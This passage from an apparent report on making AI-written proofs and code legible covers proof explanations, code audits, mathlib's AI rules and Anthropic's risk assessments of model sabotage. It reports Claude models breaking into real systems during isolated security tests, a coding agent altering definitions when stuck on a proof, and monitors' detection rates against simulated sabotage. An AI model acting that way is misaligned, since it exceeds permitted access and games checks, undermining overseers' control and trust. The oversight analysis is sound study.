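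Kim and Lee's reward penalises the translator for making a wrong answer convincing, so training doesn't encourage it to disguise the solver's mistakes. But they call a translation faithful if it gives the same final answer as the solver, which 99.8 percent did. A translation could replace the solver's reasoning with another route to the same answer and still count as faithful. Kim and Lee noticed that the translations became shorter and better organised, but they didn't have people judge them.

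Models don't reliably become easier to follow as they improve. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 reasoning traces (worked solutions), both correct and incorrect, from 12 open models. For problems that these models had solved, they gave two much weaker models increasingly long portions of each trace and recorded how often the weaker models then reached the right answer. Traces from more accurate models tended to help slightly less (correlation −0.39). The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh out of 12 for helpfulness, but Kimi-K2-Thinking, also among the most accurate, ranked first.

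Short traces weren't always the most helpful either. Gemma-3-12B's traces averaged 686 tokens and it ranked seventh, while OpenReasoning-32B's averaged 5,716 and it ranked second. A weaker model can benefit from a trace that a person finds unclear, and a trace records work in progress, not a finished program. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat brevity as a measure of legibility.

No published study appears to have trained a coding model in this way, although Kirchner and colleagues named coding as a next step. Training could have a weaker agent add a feature to the finished code, and reward the model that wrote it only if the addition works. This would be closer to maintenance than asking a verifier whether the code is correct, which is probably the wrong thing to ask, since tests or proofs can often establish correctness better. Patel's experiment, in which agents did somewhat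 worse when they built on agent-written code, already has most of the set-up this would need.

### Explaining the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

An explanation can follow a proof within days. Levent Alpöge released a proof on 20 November 2026, and Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, finished a 164-page guide to it the next day and a 265-page version the day after. He wrote them with the AI systems Claude, Codex and Gemini. The guide covers only the Riemann zeta function, not the more general theorems in Alpöge's release.

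The guide deduces the Riemann hypothesis from two estimates, which it proves from published theorems, and one main inequality, an upper bound for a weighted sum over powers of primes. It then reduces this inequality to thirteen hypotheses stated in the language of classical number theory. It proves none of the thirteen outright, but it identifies what it takes from the Lean code and works through the simplest case in full.

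A number theorist can therefore follow the high-level argument without knowing Lean, and can see where the explanation stops. This is a real improvement on 17 million lines of code with no paper. But if one of the thirteen hypotheses differs from what the Lean code proves, the guide has a gap, even though the theorem is still true. Rubinstein calls the guide a work in progress.

The rewritten proof that Luke Sernau and colleagues posted on 25 November takes a different approach, because it is itself Lean code. It has a compact edition of 76,000 lines and a readable edition of about 300,000. The readable edition is about four times as long, which is another reason not to equate short with readable. Andrew Sutherland at MIT ran checks on both editions. Because a computer can check the readable edition, it can replace the original, and readers don't need to ask whether the two match line by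 line. But 300,000 lines of Lean is far more than most mathematicians would read.

Rubinstein's guide also predates the rewrite by three days, so it describes the longer version. Where Sernau's team changed how the argument proceeds, readers of the guide may not find the same steps in the shorter code.

### Rewriting AI papers and Lean files for people

Some AI-written work comes with a paper that is also hard to follow. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a commentator who says that most of OpenAI's October papers were hard to read, even for experts. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow asked Claude for a better-written version of one of them, the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, and got one. The conjecture is about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. The commentator asks why OpenAI hadn't done the same before publishing, and expects people to read, understand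 and where necessary fix the proofs, but thinks this will take time. A readable rewrite may still omit a condition or hide a gap, so Fortnow's version needs to be checked against the original before anyone relies on its details.

The company Axiom's AI system, AxiomProver, proved a new theorem about prime numbers in Lean from a description in ordinary language. Mathematicians at Axiom then worked from the Lean code to write *Almost all primes are partially regular* (Chen, Cummins and colleagues, 2026) without using AI. At least at first glance, the proofs that the system found "do not resemble the narrative presented in this paper". Lean code has to state every routine step, and it often takes whichever route the library makes convenient. More than 1,000 of the roughly 3,500 lines in AxiomProver's proof establish a bound that the paper gets by citing a classical theorem.

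Chen and colleagues describe working through the code, reconstructing the ideas behind it and then deciding what to leave out. The resulting paper is close to a second proof of the same theorem. As with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper, the Lean check therefore doesn't cover every step. This does no harm here, because the paper is short and uses standard methods, so an expert can referee it without the Lean code.

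### Tools that shorten or restructure proofs

In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to shorten Lean proofs. A simple tool first deletes steps that do nothing. The model then proposes many shorter versions, Lean rejects the invalid ones, and the model starts its next attempt from the shortest valid one.

This shortened AI-written proofs by 87 percent on average on miniF2F, a collection of school-level competition problems. The reduction was 57 percent on PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems, and 49 percent on four proofs from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. One of those four originally filled 4,357 lines, 16 times the length of its informal version, and more than half of it remained after shortening.

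Gu and colleagues measured simplicity by counting the tokens in a proof, ignoring comments, so deleting a helpful intermediate step counts as an improvement. Some of the shorter proofs also ran much more slowly, because the model had replaced an efficient argument with a brute-force check of every case. A reader learns little about why a theorem is true from a proof that has Lean check every case.

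In *Proof-Refactor*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) aim for better structure instead. Their system finds parts of a proof that might be useful elsewhere, turns them into general lemmas, proves the lemmas, and rebuilds the original proof around them. In one example, an 86-line proof contained a long argument that a particular set of rational numbers is compact, a property that makes a set behave in some ways as if it were finite. The system replaced that argument with a general lemma about when a sequence converges and a fact already in mathlib. The new proof had 52 lines, and its main steps were much easier to pick out.

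An AI judge scored the refactored proofs for structure, readability and similar qualities. Proof-Refactor scored an average of 0.45 points higher than Claude Code with a standard set of refactoring instructions on 96 PutnamBench proofs (4.19 against 3.75). On 12 proofs from the 2025 Putnam competition, it scored an average of 0.31 points higher, even though it removed fewer words than Claude Code did.

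These gains are uncertain. Fu and colleagues compared the judge's preferences with a human review of 28 problems, and the two matched on 75 percent, where guessing would give about 50. In a smaller set of comparisons, the system lost 52 percent and won 39 percent but had a higher average score, probably because a few large improvements outweighed more frequent small losses. All the proofs were also for self-contained competition problems, and such proofs are much easier to reorganise than a large library whose parts depend on one another.

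### Testing whether an explanation matches a proof

A readable version helps people oversee a piece of work only if it describes the work they are relying on. With Sernau's rewrite and both of these tools, the readable version is also Lean code, so the checker can confirm that it proves the same theorem, and people can then use it in place of the original. It is much harder to check a prose version against the original.

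Somebody could write each of the Riemann guide's thirteen hypotheses as a Lean statement and check whether Alpöge's code proves it. If it proved all thirteen, and someone had also proved in Lean that they imply the main inequality, the guide would describe a complete route to the theorem. People would have to compare thirteen statements with their wording in the guide, which is far less work than comparing 265 pages with 17 million lines.

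Even then, the original proof might take a different route from the guide. Lean records which results each proof uses, so a reader could check whether the main theorem depends on the steps the guide presents as essential. If the code never uses one of them, the guide describes a different argument, which may still be a good one.

Existing guides to the code vary in how closely they follow it. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* maps all 175,187 files and lets readers highlight the steps of the argument. The steps come from a blueprint by a GitHub user who searched the code, read parts of it, and matched names in it to Alpöge's account of the argument. The map marks some matches as weak, and its notes call the blueprint "one reader's interpretation". The map is a sensible place to start exploring the code, but it isn't evidence of how the proof works.

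*Machine-checked proofs, opened up for reading* (Naskręcki, 2026) closely links the readable version of an arithmetic proof to the formal one. Readers can trace every dependency and switch between the exact formulas and a more readable notation. What they see is accurate, but they can't tell from a complete list of dependencies which few steps contain the main idea.

### Testing whether an explanation matches a program

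An explanation of a program should let a reader predict what the program will do. A reviewer can test this by reading only the explanation, writing down the results they expect for some inputs, and then running the program.

Suppose someone explains the longer room-booking function by saying that two bookings overlap if each starts before the other ends. This rule correctly predicts the function's output for every ordinary pair of bookings, but not for a booking from 9 to 9, where the long and plain versions disagree. The explanation is fully accurate only for the plain version. A thousand random tests with valid bookings would miss the error, so the reviewer also has to test odd inputs.

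Predicting the effect of an edit is a stricter test of an explanation. Another explanation might correctly say that the labels 0 and 1 make endings sort before beginnings, so that touching bookings don't overlap. A reader might then conclude that swapping the labels would make touching bookings overlap. But swapping them breaks the function, because the labels also control the count, which the explanation left out. Trying the edit on a copy would reveal the problem in seconds.

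If the readable version is itself a program, the owner can run it in place of the original, so people read the same code that customers use. Before switching, the owner can run both on the same inputs and investigate every difference, or try to prove that they always agree. If the readable version is too slow to use, a proof that the two agree lets people study it while the faster one runs, as in de Moura's shortcut. The proof has to cover any behavior that other parts of the system rely on, including the handling of errors and invalid inputs.

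All these tests apply to only one version of the program. Somebody has to run them again after each change, or the explanation may become misleading without anyone noticing.

### The cost in expert time

No published study appears to have measured how many expert hours it takes to explain a large AI-written proof or program. Rubinstein's guide suggests that writing a draft is now the quick part. At an assumed rate of an hour a page, a specialist would need more than six working weeks to check the 265 pages, and the thirteen hypotheses would still need proofs. Dense mathematics can easily take longer than an hour a page.

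A readable explanation of a famous theorem is worth writing afterwards, because the statement won't change and thousands of people may use the explanation. A program may change every day, and perhaps only two people will ever need to understand a particular part of it. Anthropic merges more than 30,000 changes a day, so checking an explanation of each one for two minutes would take more than 1,000 hours a day.

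It therefore makes sense to explain proofs afterwards, when people know which ones matter, but to put more effort into making code readable from the start. Where code still needs an explanation, the agent that writes it could attach a few predictions of how it will behave on unusual inputs and after likely edits, and the project could test them automatically after every change. People would then have to review the failures and check that the agent had chosen predictions that could have turned out wrong.

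## What a safety audit of AI-written code has to read

A safety auditor comes to the code later than a reviewer does, perhaps after an accident or because a regulator wants assurance, and has to judge a whole system that somebody else commissioned and that may already be in use. The auditor also has to work out what the system could do if a sensor failed, the memory filled up or a user did something untested. A reviewer usually sees one change soon after it is written and can ask for a better version before accepting it.

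Tests help less with this because dangerous conditions may be very rare. If a fault appears once in ten million hours of driving, a 10,000-hour test has about a 0.1 percent chance of revealing it. But if a million owners each drive for an hour a day, one of them will encounter it about every ten days. To find such a fault before drivers encounter it, somebody has to reason about the code, either by reading it or by using tools that analyse it.

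### Coding rules for safety-critical software

Engineers who write software for spacecraft, cars and medical devices often have to follow rules that keep it readable. Gerard Holzmann of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory published one of the best-known sets in *The Power of Ten* (2006), for programs in the language C. Many organisations had guidelines with more than a hundred rules, and he thought these had little effect on what programmers actually wrote. He chose ten, most of which a tool can check. These are the ones that matter most to a reader:

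| Rule | Holzmann's reason |
|---|---|
| A function should fit on one printed page, or about 60 lines | People should be able to understand and verify it as a unit |
| No `goto` jumps, and no recursion (functions that call themselves, directly or through others) | The code is clearer, and tools can more easily prove limits on what it does |
| Every loop needs a fixed upper limit that a tool can confirm | The program cannot get stuck in a loop |
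| Each piece of data should be visible to as little of the program as possible | Less code can corrupt it, and anyone tracing a wrong value has fewer places to look |
| Little use of the preprocessor, which rewrites C code before it is compiled | It can hide what the code does, and ten on-off settings can produce 1,024 versions to test |
| Limited use of pointers, which refer to data by its location in memory | They make it hard to follow how data moves through the program |

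Holzmann also wanted programmers to turn on every compiler warning and rewrite any code that triggered one, even if the warning was wrong. He argued that too many people had dismissed a warning as false and found out much later that it was right. That is a good reason for the rule, even though false alarms from verifiers didn't help predict how well people understood code in De Silva's study.

The 60-line limit is based on an experienced engineer's judgement rather than an experiment, and obscure code can satisfy it. The long version of the booking function, for example, has only eight lines. A coding agent could also cut a 300-line function into five arbitrary pieces that are harder to follow. The rules about recursion and loops are more useful to an auditor because they limit what the program can do. If no function can call itself, for example, a tool can calculate the most memory that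 a chain of function calls will need.

### The examination of Toyota's throttle software

In 2007, Jean Bookout's 2005 Toyota Camry sped out of control in Oklahoma and crashed, injuring her and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. In *Bookout v. Toyota* (2013), a jury had to decide whether the car's throttle software was to blame. Michael Barr, an expert on such software, testified for the plaintiffs after he and a team of engineers had spent about 18 months examining the code.

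Barr told the jury that 67 functions had a cyclomatic complexity above 50, which he considered untestable. The function that calculated the throttle angle scored above 100, which he considered unmaintainable. The program also had about 10,000 global variables, pieces of data that any part of the program can change, so tracing one wrong value could mean searching all of the code.

High complexity doesn't prove that a program is dangerous. Barr's more direct evidence was that a small corruption of memory could stop one task while the rest of the software kept running. That task controlled the throttle and ran several of the safety checks, and the system meant to detect such failures could miss that it had stopped. When engineers deliberately stopped the task in a running car, the driver could lose control of the throttle. Barr couldn't show that this had happened in Bookout's car, and Toyota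 denied that its software was at fault. The jury awarded three million dollars, and Toyota settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages.

In 2011, by contrast, NASA engineers had found no electronic fault that would explain the large unintended throttle openings drivers had reported. They had studied the problem for about ten months for the US road-safety regulator, and they stressed that their finding didn't prove such a fault was impossible.

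Barr's team had more time than NASA and could read a program that NASA had not examined, which ran on a second chip that monitored the main processor. NASA had understood that the main processor's memory could detect and correct errors, but Barr found that the 2005 Camry's could not. Toyota had told NASA that the main processor's program used at most 41 percent of its stack, the memory that keeps track of function calls. Barr's team calculated 94 percent, not counting recursion, which could push the figure higher.

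NASA couldn't have learned from tidier code what kind of memory was in the car. It might have helped with the stack, because a tool could have checked Toyota's figure if the code had contained no recursion. The case supports rules that make a program easier to analyse, but it is also a warning that auditors who read the code can be misled about everything around it.

### Code review in Anthropic's safety argument

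AI developers now have to make a similar case about software that their own models write. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* considers whether Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, could help cause a catastrophe by sabotaging the company's work, for example by distorting safety research or leaving security flaws in code. Anthropic judged this risk "very low but not negligible".

How likely Anthropic thinks serious harm is depends partly on how much of the models' work people read. It considers serious harm very unlikely if models can't reliably do complex technical work and people are heavily involved in reviewing what they produce, and highly plausible if models routinely do major technical work with very little human oversight.

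In February, a person had to review code before it entered one of Anthropic's shared code bases. A Claude model also checked each change for common errors, obvious security problems and differences between what the change was supposed to do and what it did, but it couldn't block a change. These reviews covered most of the important code for developing models and running the company's systems, but only some of its research code.

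Anthropic rated code review and its other monitoring together as a moderate safeguard against targeted sabotage of safety research and against planted security flaws. It relied at least as much on evidence that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to attempt sabotage and would struggle to do it subtly.

Anthropic also argued that it doesn't need to catch every attempt, because finding a few would lead it to search for the rest. Like the company's sampling of approved changes, this works better against repeated attempts than against a single one. Obscure code makes both deliberate and accidental faults harder to find, and reviewers who can't follow one part of the code may miss every attempt in it.

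Anthropic reported that a separate system, which monitors Claude Code sessions, caught 91 percent of 187 simulated attacks. It published no detection rate for pull-request review, so an outsider can't tell whether 10 percent is too high or too low. Anthropic also acknowledged that another human check is weak. Staff approve commands before an agent runs them, but nearly all the commands are harmless, and Anthropic thinks this has made people less careful. Most users also approve code changes automatically. Yu and colleagues suspected a similar effect among people who reviewed many agent-written pull requests.

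By October, the Claude Code team was letting some changes merge without human approval, so an argument based on mandatory human review would need revising for that code. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists pull-request reviews and measures such as sandboxing as "blocking interventions". Anthropic had by then raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It did so because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), and not because of anything it had found in its code.

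The August assessment also has a narrower scope. In February, Anthropic listed innocent mistakes in high-stakes settings among the possible causes of harm, but the August threat model excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes, as the blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The exclusion may be sensible in an assessment of whether models act against their developers' wishes, but a company still needs a separate audit for honest mistakes, which were enough to kill somebody if Barr was right about Toyota. There is some reason to expect such mistakes, since Anthropic's staff reported in February that Opus 4.6 had trouble finding simple solutions and keeping track of large code bases. Later models may be better at both.

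### What METR could check

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed several parts of these assessments. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covers a document almost identical to the sabotage section of the February report. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions from METR and showed it a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages removed from the public version. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found significant problems with the reasoning. It would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

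The private answers changed some of METR's views. For instance, METR had objected that Anthropic gave too little information about whether its training rewarded models for seeking power. METR downgraded this to a minor objection after Anthropic shared more results from an automatic scan of its training tasks, mentioned that the scan had failed on 4 percent of them, and described a basic human check of those. Anthropic also told METR that one of its published experiments had methodological problems, which made METR slightly more suspicious of the others.

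None of the private material METR lists is source code. METR accepted Anthropic's reasoning about planted security flaws, but no one could measure from documents and answers how often Anthropic's reviewers notice a serious fault. METR audited the argument that the code is safe, which is useful, but it had to trust Anthropic's account of how people review the code.

Outside reviewers had even less information for the part of the August report that covers pull-request reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only Anthropic's internal version of the report for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they call "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR expects different terms in future.

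Anthropic gave METR much more access, including extensive unpublished data, for its assessment of how much AI is speeding up AI research. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Greater access may not explain that disagreement, but underlying data can reveal mistakes that don't show up in a summary. In an earlier review of the same subject, METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

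Neither METR nor Barr set out to measure whether clearer code would have changed their findings. The nearest evidence is Singh's experiment, in which developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex, but they were judging single revisions, not a whole system. Auditors could collect better evidence as they work by recording how long they spend on each part of a program and which faults they find there. If later failures kept coming from hard-to-read parts that the auditors had passed, this would suggest that they missed faults because the code was unclear. They would have to allow for the difficulty of each part's task, because the most complicated functions often do the hardest jobs.

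### What an auditor needs besides readable code

An auditor can often see what a program does without knowing whether that is wrong. The longer booking function, for instance, ignores a booking from 9 to 9, which is a fault only if the owner wanted such bookings to count. A safety auditor needs a written record of what the designers intended, such as what the throttle should do if its controlling task stops.

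A history of changes shows when a risky behaviour first appeared and what else changed with it. For AI-written code, the history can include the request and the agent's transcript as well as the final text. Transcripts let investigators ask questions that nobody thought of at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched its records after Claude models broke into real systems during security tests that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents. While gathering transcripts to share with METR in August, Anthropic noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January.

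Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The search was possible only because Anthropic had kept the transcripts, and preparing them for an outsider exposed a gap in its earlier work. The search also relied on Claude to judge the behaviour of Claude models, so an independent auditor would want to recheck a sample with people or another company's model.

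Auditors also need people who can answer questions. InfoQ reports that the Claude Code team no longer expects anyone to have a complete picture of its program. But Wang and colleagues use the phrase "You land it, you own it", so an auditor should at least be able to find out who was responsible for a change, though that person may never have read the code closely.

NASA had access to Toyota's engineers and still ended up with wrong information about the car's memory. Auditors therefore need ways to check what people tell them, including a working copy of the system and the details of its hardware. They could ask a component's owner what the component will do when a particular part fails, then cause that failure in the copy. If the owner can't answer or gets it wrong, nobody may be ready to deal with that failure in the real system, even if the code handles it correctly.

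## Curated libraries and contribution rules as models for a standard

The volunteers who run proof libraries and open-source software have always had to decide what is clear enough to accept, and several projects now have written rules for AI-generated contributions. A company or an auditor could borrow from these rules instead of inventing a standard. Mathlib's rules are the strictest. Because Lean checks the proofs, mathlib's reviewers can concentrate on whether other people will be able to use and maintain them.

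### What mathlib accepts

A proposal to mathlib must compile with no missing proofs before anyone can merge it. *MathlibPR* (2026), which tests whether AI models can predict mathlib's decisions, reports that acceptance then depends on whether the contribution suits a maintained library.

According to Mathlib's guide for contributors, new material should be something a mathematics department would teach or study. It should also interest some of the maintainers, who will have to repair it as Lean and the rest of the library change. Contributors have to follow guides on style, naming and documentation, and should divide their work into small, self-contained pull requests. Maintainers often look first at pull requests marked "easy", a label that excludes most changes of more than 25 lines and any change that adds a definition.

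The naming rules help people search the library, because someone who knows them can often guess a theorem's name without having seen it. For example, `Nat.le_succ_of_le` is the theorem that, for natural numbers, "less than or equal to the successor" follows from "less than or equal".

Reviewers also look for duplication. *ProofJudge* (Caldwell, 2026) describes a proposal that proved a fact about closed maps, a type of function in topology. Its author hadn't noticed that mathlib already contained most of the argument. The accepted version replaced the proof with one line that used the existing result. Lean would accept either version, but the short one leaves less to repair if a definition changes. For similar reasons, reviewers ask for general theorems. A fact proved only for the real numbers can't be used for the complex numbers, even if the same argument works for both.

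Anyone may comment on a proposal. An official reviewer can then recommend it to the maintainers, who make the final decision. *Growing Mathlib* (2025) compares reviewers and maintainers to a journal's referees and editors, and says most maintainers also have teaching, administrative or supervision duties. In September 2025, just under 2,000 pull requests were open. Rothgang later counted 28 maintainers, which works out to about 70 open pull requests each.

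### Mathlib's rules on AI

Under the mathlib guide, contributors who use AI must explain in the pull request which tools they used and how. Rothgang (2025) had argued for this rule in *policy proposal* because people and AI systems make different kinds of mistakes, so he would review their work differently. Contributors must also understand everything the AI system wrote and be able to vouch for it. If they can't, they may be leaving the real work to others, according to the guide.

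The guide stated in March 2026 that AI-written code falls far short of mathlib's standard, and that meeting this standard requires understanding Lean and writing it by hand. Mathlib doesn't appear to have revised this judgement since, although AI systems have become much better at proving theorems.

In February, *Potentially useful results from an AI-assisted formalization* (Paris, 2026) offered the mathlib community a list of results from a 28,800-line project that AI agents had written. David Loeffler looked through it and found that many of the results duplicated existing ones in mathlib. One classical theorem on the list was only a definition of the claim, with no proof, like the misstated `Fermat` line in Buzzard's example. Another "statement" ended in the word `True`, so it had no mathematical content.

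Paris replied that the project also contained 981 proved theorems, and that the unproved statements had been included on purpose for agents to work on later. That may be true, but Loeffler had to open the files to learn what they contained. Johan Commelin, a maintainer giving a personal opinion, answered that AI systems are built in a way that makes their code look useful and polished. He thought other projects should use such code heavily before mathlib considers adopting it.

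### How AI-written libraries differ

The next theorem is based on a small example that Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, uses. It shows three choices that affect whether anyone can reuse a proof:

```lean
theorem le_next (a b c : ℕ) (h₁ : a ≤ b) (h₂ : b ≤ c) : a ≤ c + 1 := by
  have h₃ : a ≤ c := Nat.le_trans h₁ h₂
  exact Nat.le_succ_of_le h₃
```

The line that starts with `have` proves an inline claim, *a* ≤ *c*, that can be used only inside this proof. That does no harm here, because mathlib already has the fact it relies on. If the claim had taken 50 lines to prove, the next person who needed it would have to copy those lines or prove it again.

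The round brackets around `a b c` make the three numbers explicit arguments, so anyone using the theorem must supply them along with the two facts `h₁` and `h₂`. With curly brackets, Lean would work out the numbers from the facts. If the author had written `private` before `theorem`, no other file could use the result.

*Lean Census* counted such choices in mathlib, two other human-written libraries and four AI-generated ones. It also counted instances, which are declarations that something is an example of a general structure. Declaring the integers a group, for example, makes every theorem about groups apply to them automatically. The last column of the table covers the one-off proofs and counterexamples that mathlib's community writes and reviews but keeps outside the main library.

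| | Human-written libraries | AI-generated libraries | Mathlib's one-off proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inline claims per theorem | 0.21–0.64 | 0.81–3.22 | 0.89 |
| Private declarations | 1–4% | 14–37% | 3.3% |
| Theorems with three or more explicit arguments | 23–31% | 44–54% | 19% |
| Instances, as a share of declarations | 5.4–10.7% | 0.8–3.2% | 6.4% |

The one-off proofs have about as many inline claims as the AI-generated libraries with the fewest. So purpose probably explains part of the gap in inline claims, since someone who wants a single theorem has little reason to turn each step into a lemma. Purpose doesn't explain the other three rows, where the one-off proofs look like the rest of mathlib.

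Many AI-written lemmas also support only one later result. Atlas, a library from Meta, divides its proofs into steps, but 61 percent of its text is in declarations that the library uses exactly once, compared with 31 percent in mathlib.

The census classifies a library as human-written if people review every contribution, even if AI tools drafted some of it. The differences it finds may therefore come from review as much as from authorship. If so, the results would be more useful to someone designing a standard, because they would mean that review changes what a library looks like. But seven libraries are too few to establish this. Mathlib has also had years of reorganisation that the younger libraries haven't had, and its subject areas differ by a factor of seventeen on inline claims.

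Nobody has tested whether these numbers measure what reviewers mean by quality. Some would also be easy to meet if a company made them targets. An agent could delete the word `private` throughout a library in a few seconds without making any of its lemmas more useful.

### Mathlib as a yardstick

Aryal measured 96 projects from OpenAI's mathematics and asked whether their intermediate claims were worth having. In the small theorem above, the claim `h₃` isn't needed, because `Nat.le_succ_of_le (Nat.le_trans h₁ h₂)` proves the same thing in fewer steps. Naming a step saves space only if the proof uses it more than once. If the argument for a step has size *p* and the proof uses it *u* times, naming it pays when

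(*u* − 1) × *p* > *u* + 1.

If a proof uses an argument of size 10 three times, the left side is 20 and the right side is 4, so naming the argument saves 16 steps. If a proof uses an argument only once, the left side is always 0.

By this measure, 40 percent of OpenAI's proofs would be shorter without their intermediate claims, compared with 13 percent of mathlib's. OpenAI's proofs also repeat arguments that could have been named once and reused. They achieve 31 percent of the shortening possible through reuse, while mathlib's achieve 73 percent. Automatic tactics cause some of that difference, because they generate repetitive steps that no author could name. In proofs that don't use those tactics, the figures are 55 percent for OpenAI and 86 percent for mathlib.

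A shorter proof isn't always clearer. About three-quarters of the intermediate claims in mathlib are used only once, so they organise the proof without shortening it, and they may help the reader. The possible savings are also small, since reuse could halve the length of at most 2.3 percent of the proofs in any collection that Aryal studied.

Aryal warns against treating distance from mathlib as a measure of quality. Reviewers rewrite contributions in mathlib's house style, so the distance partly measures conformity to that style. Mathlib is a general library, while OpenAI's projects aim at particular results and cover different subjects. A proof's detailed steps also depend on which tactics its author called. Finally, the comparison excludes proofs that don't compile with a single version of mathlib, and longer proofs are more likely to break.

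Mathlib recently replaced one arithmetic tactic, `omega`, with another that does the same job. When Aryal counted the two as different, the measured distance between OpenAI's proofs and mathlib rose from 280 to 316 bits, although nobody's reasoning had changed. If a company scored AI-written code by how closely it resembled the company's older code, every change of convention would likewise change the scores. OpenAI's proofs were not longer than proofs from two human research projects and left about as many assumptions unused, so they stood out only for their extra claims.

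### Whether AI can do mathlib's reviewing

In the paper that contains the closed-map example, Caldwell tested six AI models on 218 theorems and definitions from past mathlib proposals. Each model scored both the first version and the version that mathlib finally accepted, with no indication that there was another. The models could search the library while scoring, and their criteria included structure, use of existing results and adherence to mathlib's conventions.

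The models preferred the accepted version in 63.5 to 80.8 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This is good evidence that reviewers' taste is not purely personal and that a model can detect much of it. But running the same model again reversed between a fifth and nearly half of its verdicts, so a contributor who asked twice could get different answers.

The test also differs from a maintainer's job because Caldwell used only proposals that had changed substantially during review, all of which mathlib eventually accepted. The results therefore don't show how often a model would approve something that mathlib ought to refuse. A review by the best model, Claude Sonnet 5, costs about $1.40 a pair, far less than an expert's time, so authors could sensibly run one before asking a person to look.

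### Libraries with little or no human review

Mathlib's standards can slow AI work in Lean, because AI systems can't work on a problem until somebody has defined the objects it is about. Buzzard (2026) raised this with the Lean community in February in *sloplib*, asking what exactly would go wrong if AI systems filled a copy of mathlib with badly written but valid proofs and maintained it themselves.

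Joseph Myers replied that the waste might multiply. If each layer of a theory is ten times as long as it needs to be, a theory with *n* layers would be 10ⁿ times too long. Another participant feared that the library would no longer fit on a mathematician's own computer. Buzzard ran into that problem when he tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

They also disagreed about how hard it is to check definitions. Buzzard thought people could check the important ones quickly, while Chris Henson said that checking AI-written definitions already took him a lot of effort. Buzzard later counted about 5,600 lines behind the statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which suggests that Henson was closer to the truth, at least for theorems of that kind.

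Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin drafted a plan for a proof library called "merely true", though Morrison said in February that they had never launched it. *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance* quotes the plan in full. The library would automatically merge any proof that compiled, as long as it had no gaps or added axioms and came from an identifiable contributor. Nobody would have to check it for duplication, generality or documentation. Whenever mathlib moved to a new version of Lean, the maintainers would delete every file that no longer compiled and invite AI agents to repair and restore it.

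The blogger who quotes the plan fears that large parts of the library would regularly vanish, which would be awkward for anyone who had built on them. The plan also has no step for checking that a statement means what its name suggests. Such a library could be a useful source of proofs but a poor place to look up whether somebody has proved a particular theorem.

By November 2026, the Tau Ceti library had about 6.5 million lines, nearly three times as many as mathlib. According to Tau Ceti's description, AI systems write and review all the mathematics, while people write the instructions for reviewers and the roadmaps, which set out what to formalise. The instructions cover many of mathlib's concerns, including reuse, generality, naming and documentation. They also require the AI reviewers to check for empty statements and for proofs that only move the difficulty somewhere else. A pull request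 can add up to 3,000 lines, which is a very large change for a person to read.

In the census, Tau Ceti was one of the two AI-generated libraries whose proofs were structured most like mathlib's. But 14 percent of its declarations were private and 44 percent of its theorems had three or more explicit arguments, so the written instructions haven't been enough to reproduce mathlib's conventions. Tau Ceti's founders leave curation, clarity and understanding to libraries that people write. They won't submit its material to mathlib, but mathlib's contributors are free to adapt it.

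Tau Ceti's founders accept that nobody should trust an AI-written definition at first. They hope trust will grow as more theorems build on each definition and connect it to other parts of mathematics. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis described much the same process among mathematicians in 1979. An AI agent may be less useful than a mathematician as a critic of an odd definition. In the February discussion, Shreyas Srinivas described a coding agent that got stuck on a proof and started changing the definitions.

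*Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI* (2026) proposes a compromise for a library in one branch of applied mathematics. People would confirm the statements, but nobody would read the proofs. The table compares the four approaches.

| Library | Who judges the statements | Who judges the proofs, beyond the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | People | People |
| Inverse-problems proposal | People | Nobody |
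| Tau Ceti | AI reviewers, following instructions that people wrote | AI reviewers, in the same way |
| "Merely true" | Nobody | Nobody |

The compromise is probably enough for someone who only wants to know which theorems are true. But it would leave the library with proofs that may be hard to repair, and would rely on AI systems to keep them working. Lean Pool's *lean-pool*, a collection of separate projects, uses automatic style checks and AI judgement in place of mathlib's human review.

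### LLVM, Rust and Python

Software projects can't leave correctness to a proof checker, so their reviewers have to look for faults as well as poor style. LLVM, a large collection of tools for building compilers, lets contributors use any AI tool, but they must read and review everything it wrote before they ask anyone else to. They must also label substantial AI-written content and be able to answer questions about it, and they remain fully accountable for it. The policy bans agents that act in the project's spaces without a person's approval, including tools that post review comments by themselves.

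LLVM's policy is meant to protect maintainers' time. Under its "golden rule", the benefit of a contribution has to outweigh the reviewing work it creates. The policy calls contributions that fail this test "extractive", a term from the writer Nadia Eghbal. Contributors can make such a change smaller, simpler or more useful. For a compiler optimisation, they can also attach a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks whether the optimisation preserves what programs do. The policy describes such a proof as a strong signal of value and correctness. The proof reduces how much reviewers have to read, though a person still decides whether the project wants the optimisation.

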